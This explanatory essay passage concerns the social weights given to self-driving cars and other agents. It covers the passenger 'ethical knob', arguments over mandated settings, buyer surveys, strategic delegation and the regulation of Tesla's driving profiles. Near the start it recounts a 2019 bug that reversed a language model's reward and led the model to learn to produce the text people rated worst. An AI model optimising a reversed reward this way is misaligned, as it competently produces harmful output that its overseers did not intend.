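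An engineer could check the sign of c by giving the car a chance to let another car pass at no loss to itself, for example while it is waiting for a passenger. The check would have to cover the values of c an operator might enter later. The narrow-street network never trained on a negative c, so nobody knows how it would drive at −0.3.

The best-known sign error in a reward happened at OpenAI, where Daniel Ziegler and colleagues were training a language model on people's ratings of its text. They reported in 2019 that a bug reversed the reward and also affected a second term in a way that kept the text fluent. The model learned to write sexually explicit text, which people had rated worst. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after training had finished. That reward contained no social weight, and no similar accident with one seems to be on record, but the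 case shows that a reversed reward can produce competent bad behaviour instead of obvious nonsense.

### A knob for the passenger

Most of the debate about who should choose a car's setting concerns rare accidents in which someone will die whatever the car does. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, proposed letting the passenger choose the setting with a knob. In the simplest version, the knob has three positions. An altruistic car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, an egoistic car does the reverse, and an impartial car minimises the number of deaths.

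Since a real car would know only the probabilities, Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. It gives the passenger's life weight x and another person's life weight 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death and chooses the option with the lower result. This is the linear mix with c = 1 − x, applied to the risk of death instead of everyday progress.

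In their example, x is 0.6. Swerving would kill the passenger with a probability of 0.5, and driving on would kill someone else with a probability of 0.9. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The car takes the option with the lower score, so it swerves. If the other person's risk were 0.7, driving on would score 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although a car that weighted both people equally would still swerve.

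Small changes in the social weight have a large effect near the selfish end. The table shows how much risk to its passenger the car accepts when driving on would certainly kill a pedestrian.

| Passenger's weight x | c | Value of the passenger's life relative to the pedestrian's | Highest risk to the passenger at which the car swerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 67% |
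| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 1.0% |

At x = 0.99, the car would kill the pedestrian to spare its passenger a 2 per cent risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept settings this extreme, and leave it to regulators or courts to decide how selfish a passenger may be. They also expect that selfish passengers would pay higher insurance premiums, because their settings put other people at greater risk.

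Their case for the knob is mainly legal. Many legal systems excuse a person who harms someone to escape serious danger that they did not cause. A driver who stays on course to survive can often rely on this defence of necessity. The defence may not cover a programmer who decides in advance that a car will kill several pedestrians to save one passenger, because the programmer is not in danger. If passengers set the knob themselves, the defence may apply to them, although they might still owe compensation.

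The defence has limits even for passengers. A human driver might be excused for failing to swerve in the heat of the moment, but someone who sets a knob at home has made a decision whichever way they set it. If the passenger's own life is not at stake, Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths regardless of the knob. If the knob allows an illegal choice, the manufacturer would be liable along with the passenger. Contissa and colleagues credit this point to Lin (2014), whose *Here's a Terrible Idea* was an early objection to adjustable ethics settings.

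### One setting for everyone, or none

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that the state should choose the ethics settings of self-driving cars, because letting owners choose would create a Prisoner's Dilemma. As Bracanović summarises their argument in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, people who would willingly choose an impartial car eventually realise that selfish owners are taking advantage of them. They then switch to selfish settings too, and more people die on the roads. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the law to require all self-driving cars to minimise harm to everyone affected.

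An accident with one passenger and three pedestrians illustrates the dilemma. Suppose that each person is equally likely to be any of the four, and that impartial cars sacrifice their passenger while selfish cars sacrifice the pedestrians. The table gives a person's chance of dying in such an accident.

| | Everyone else's car is impartial | Everyone else's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Own car is impartial | 25% | 100% |
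| Own car is selfish | 0% | 75% |

A selfish car lowers its owner's risk by 25 percentage points whatever the others choose, yet everyone is three times as likely to die if all cars are selfish as if all are impartial. If c can vary continuously, a car would sacrifice its passenger here at any c above 0.25, so a legal minimum well below full impartiality could be enough for this accident. The example assumes that everyone shares the risks equally, but a person who walks everywhere has much more to gain from the rule than one who always drives.

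Bracanović opposes letting either the passenger or the state choose the car's setting. A selfish setting treats other people merely as means to the passenger's survival, and a mandatory setting does the same to whoever must die for the greater number. The state would also be taking a moral decision away from individuals, and a majority vote would not make that right. Bracanović argues that even someone who cares only about consequences should worry about side effects. If hospitals killed healthy visitors for their organs whenever that would save five patients, people would soon fear hospitals, and cars with a rule for sacrificing people could cause similar fear. Bracanović therefore wants cars to have no rule for choosing one life over another.

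Germany's Ethics Commission on automated driving reached a similar conclusion in 2017, when it objected to offsetting one life against another. Germany passed a law on autonomous driving in 2021. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) examines how far, if at all, that law regulates such dilemmas.

The arguments against any ethics setting are much weaker in everyday traffic. A car can do without a rule for choosing between lives, but it cannot get down a narrow street without being more or less willing to wait, so even c = 0 is a setting. A driver who gives way also loses a few seconds rather than a life, and most drivers sometimes benefit when others give way. A mandatory setting has a different weakness, because if the law required c = 0.5, any two cars meeting on a narrow street would both be the hesitant kind that did badly in Killing and colleagues'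 experiment.

### What people choose for their own cars

People may agree on what all cars should do and still buy a car that does something else. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents on this problem. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

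When people imagined themselves in the car with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would always protect its passengers. In another survey, people divided 100 points among several kinds of car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy themselves.

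Most people did not want the law to decide this, either. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required the car to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a rule could delay the spread of cars that crash less often, and so cause more deaths than it prevented. They also cautioned that these were early reactions to an unfamiliar product and might not last. The participants, who were paid 25 cents each, were not necessarily typical of the country.

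In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), Celso de Melo and colleagues found that people facing ordinary conflicts of interest cooperated more when they programmed their vehicles in advance than when they drove themselves. A proposed explanation is that selfish short-term rewards are less noticeable to someone who decides in advance. The 1,225 volunteers took part in computerised social dilemmas, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Jonathan Gratch explained in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier work had suggested that people care less about others when they act through a human go-between.

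Four studies in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) also found that people bargained more fairly through an agent than face to face with the other side. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups that had to contribute to a common goal or risk a loss succeeded more often when artificial agents played on their behalf. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants wrongly believed that the agents would contribute less, a belief that could lead an owner to choose a tougher setting than necessary.

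These findings are compatible with the surveys because the studies asked different questions. Bonnefon and colleagues compared what people want for themselves with what they want for others when altruism would kill the buyer. In the low-stakes experiments by de Melo and colleagues, the comparison was between programming a car and driving it. People could well accept a car that gives way on a narrow street and refuse one that might kill them. The experiments with programmed cars are closer to the real decision about everyday social weights, although volunteers in a short game do not have to live with their choice on every trip to work.

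People may not respond best to the most altruistic setting, either. They tend to cooperate less with machines than with one another. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, a 2026 study of language-model agents in social dilemmas, found that fair agents closed this gap while selfish and altruistic ones did not.

### Sending a tougher agent than oneself

Companies have a reason to be less generous than the volunteers. An owner who cares only about profit can sometimes earn more by sending an agent with different motives, because those motives change how the other side responds. Economists call this strategic delegation.

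Suppose the owner of each firm first chooses an SVO angle for an agent, each agent learns the other's angle, and the agents then decide how much to produce. Each owner judges the result only by their own profit.

| First owner's agent | Second owner's agent | Price | First owner's profit | Second owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| −45° | 0° | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
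| −18° | −18° | 0.25 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| −45° | −45° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 45° | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

A spiteful agent produces more than a selfish one would, because extra output lowers the rival's profit. A selfish rival responds by producing less, and the spiteful agent's owner gains. When both owners reason this way, each chooses an angle of about −18°, equivalent to c = −0.5. Neither can then gain by changing its own agent, yet both earn less than they would with selfish agents. Customers benefit from this rivalry because they pay 0.25 instead of 0.33, but they would be harmed if the sellers gave weight to each other's profits.

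Toughness helps only if the rival expects it and gives way, so an owner gains nothing from a secret setting in a single meeting. But a learning rival can discover the setting over many meetings, and other drivers could come to recognise a model of car that never yields. Its owners would get through narrow streets faster until too many other people bought the same car.

Owners can also have an incentive to raise the social weight. When firms with similar products compete by setting prices, a rival usually responds to a higher price by raising its own, so an owner may gain by sending a more prosocial agent. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that a prosocial agent can also earn its owner more in Stag Hunt. Whether owners would raise or lower social weights therefore depends on the game. The volunteers' generosity may also not carry over to a company that can see from its data how much each setting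 earns.

### Driving modes on public roads

Carmakers already sell cars with a simple setting for how they drive. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called Mad Max to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that drives the car while a person watches the road. According to the release note quoted by Electrek, Mad Max has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY". The other profiles are Hurry, Standard, Chill and Sloth. InsideEVs described the profiles as setting the system's temperament.

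There is no public evidence that any of these profiles uses a social weight. Tesla describes Mad Max by its speed and lane changes, not by how much the car values other drivers' outcomes. A company could produce the same behaviour with a higher target speed, less weight on comfort or a hand-written rule for overtaking. In Tian and colleagues' terms, a fast car that often changes lanes could just as easily have a low λ, like a reckless driver, as a selfish angle.

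The profiles do show what can happen when a company replaces a measurable setting with a named style. Tesla removed owners' option to set a top speed when it introduced the profiles, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). A profile now also affects how often the car overtakes and changes lanes, and its behaviour can change considerably from one software update to the next. Some owners complained that Standard was too fast, while others found Mad Max driving below the speed limit. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has ruled out restoring the top-speed setting for now.

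In Contissa and colleagues' proposal, the person who chooses a selfish setting is responsible for it because they control it. Tesla owners must still pay speeding fines, but they have lost the most direct control over the car's speed. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, asked Tesla for more information about Mad Max in October 2025. It also described the person at the wheel as "fully responsible for driving the vehicle", according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Earlier that month, the agency had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with the driving system, based on 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The investigation covers the whole system, so these figures do not measure the effect of Mad Max.

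Tesla does not offer the five profiles in Europe. Drivers there have had a setting called Speed Offset, which lets the car exceed the limit by a chosen percentage, and another that adapts the car's speed to the surrounding traffic, as Claims Journal (2026) reported in June. Sweden, Finland and Norway raised concerns. Estonia shared the concern about speeding but approved the system because the driver remains responsible. In September, the European Transport Safety Council's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called for governments to reject both functions.

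Germany's transport ministry agreed to support EU-wide approval of Tesla's FSD if the car could exceed the speed limit by no more than 10 per cent. According to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*, the ministry accepted that slightly exceeding the limit can sometimes smooth traffic. This is a judgement about whose interests count, since smoother traffic helps nearby drivers, while faster cars are more dangerous for pedestrians.

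On 3 November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a cut in the maximum speed offset of Tesla's FSD from 50 to 10 per cent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The offset also resets to zero each time the car starts, and the system's new European name is Tesla Assisted Driving (IT之家, 2026, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*). Ten EU countries had approved the system by then, and EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15. A vote could take place on 15 December (ETSC, 2026, *Q&A*).

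European regulators could limit the offset because anyone can compare a car's speed with the legal limit. Limiting c would be much harder because the same value can produce different driving after different training. A rule for considerate cars would probably have to set standards for behaviour in specified tests, such as how often a car blocks an oncoming vehicle or forces a pedestrian to step back.
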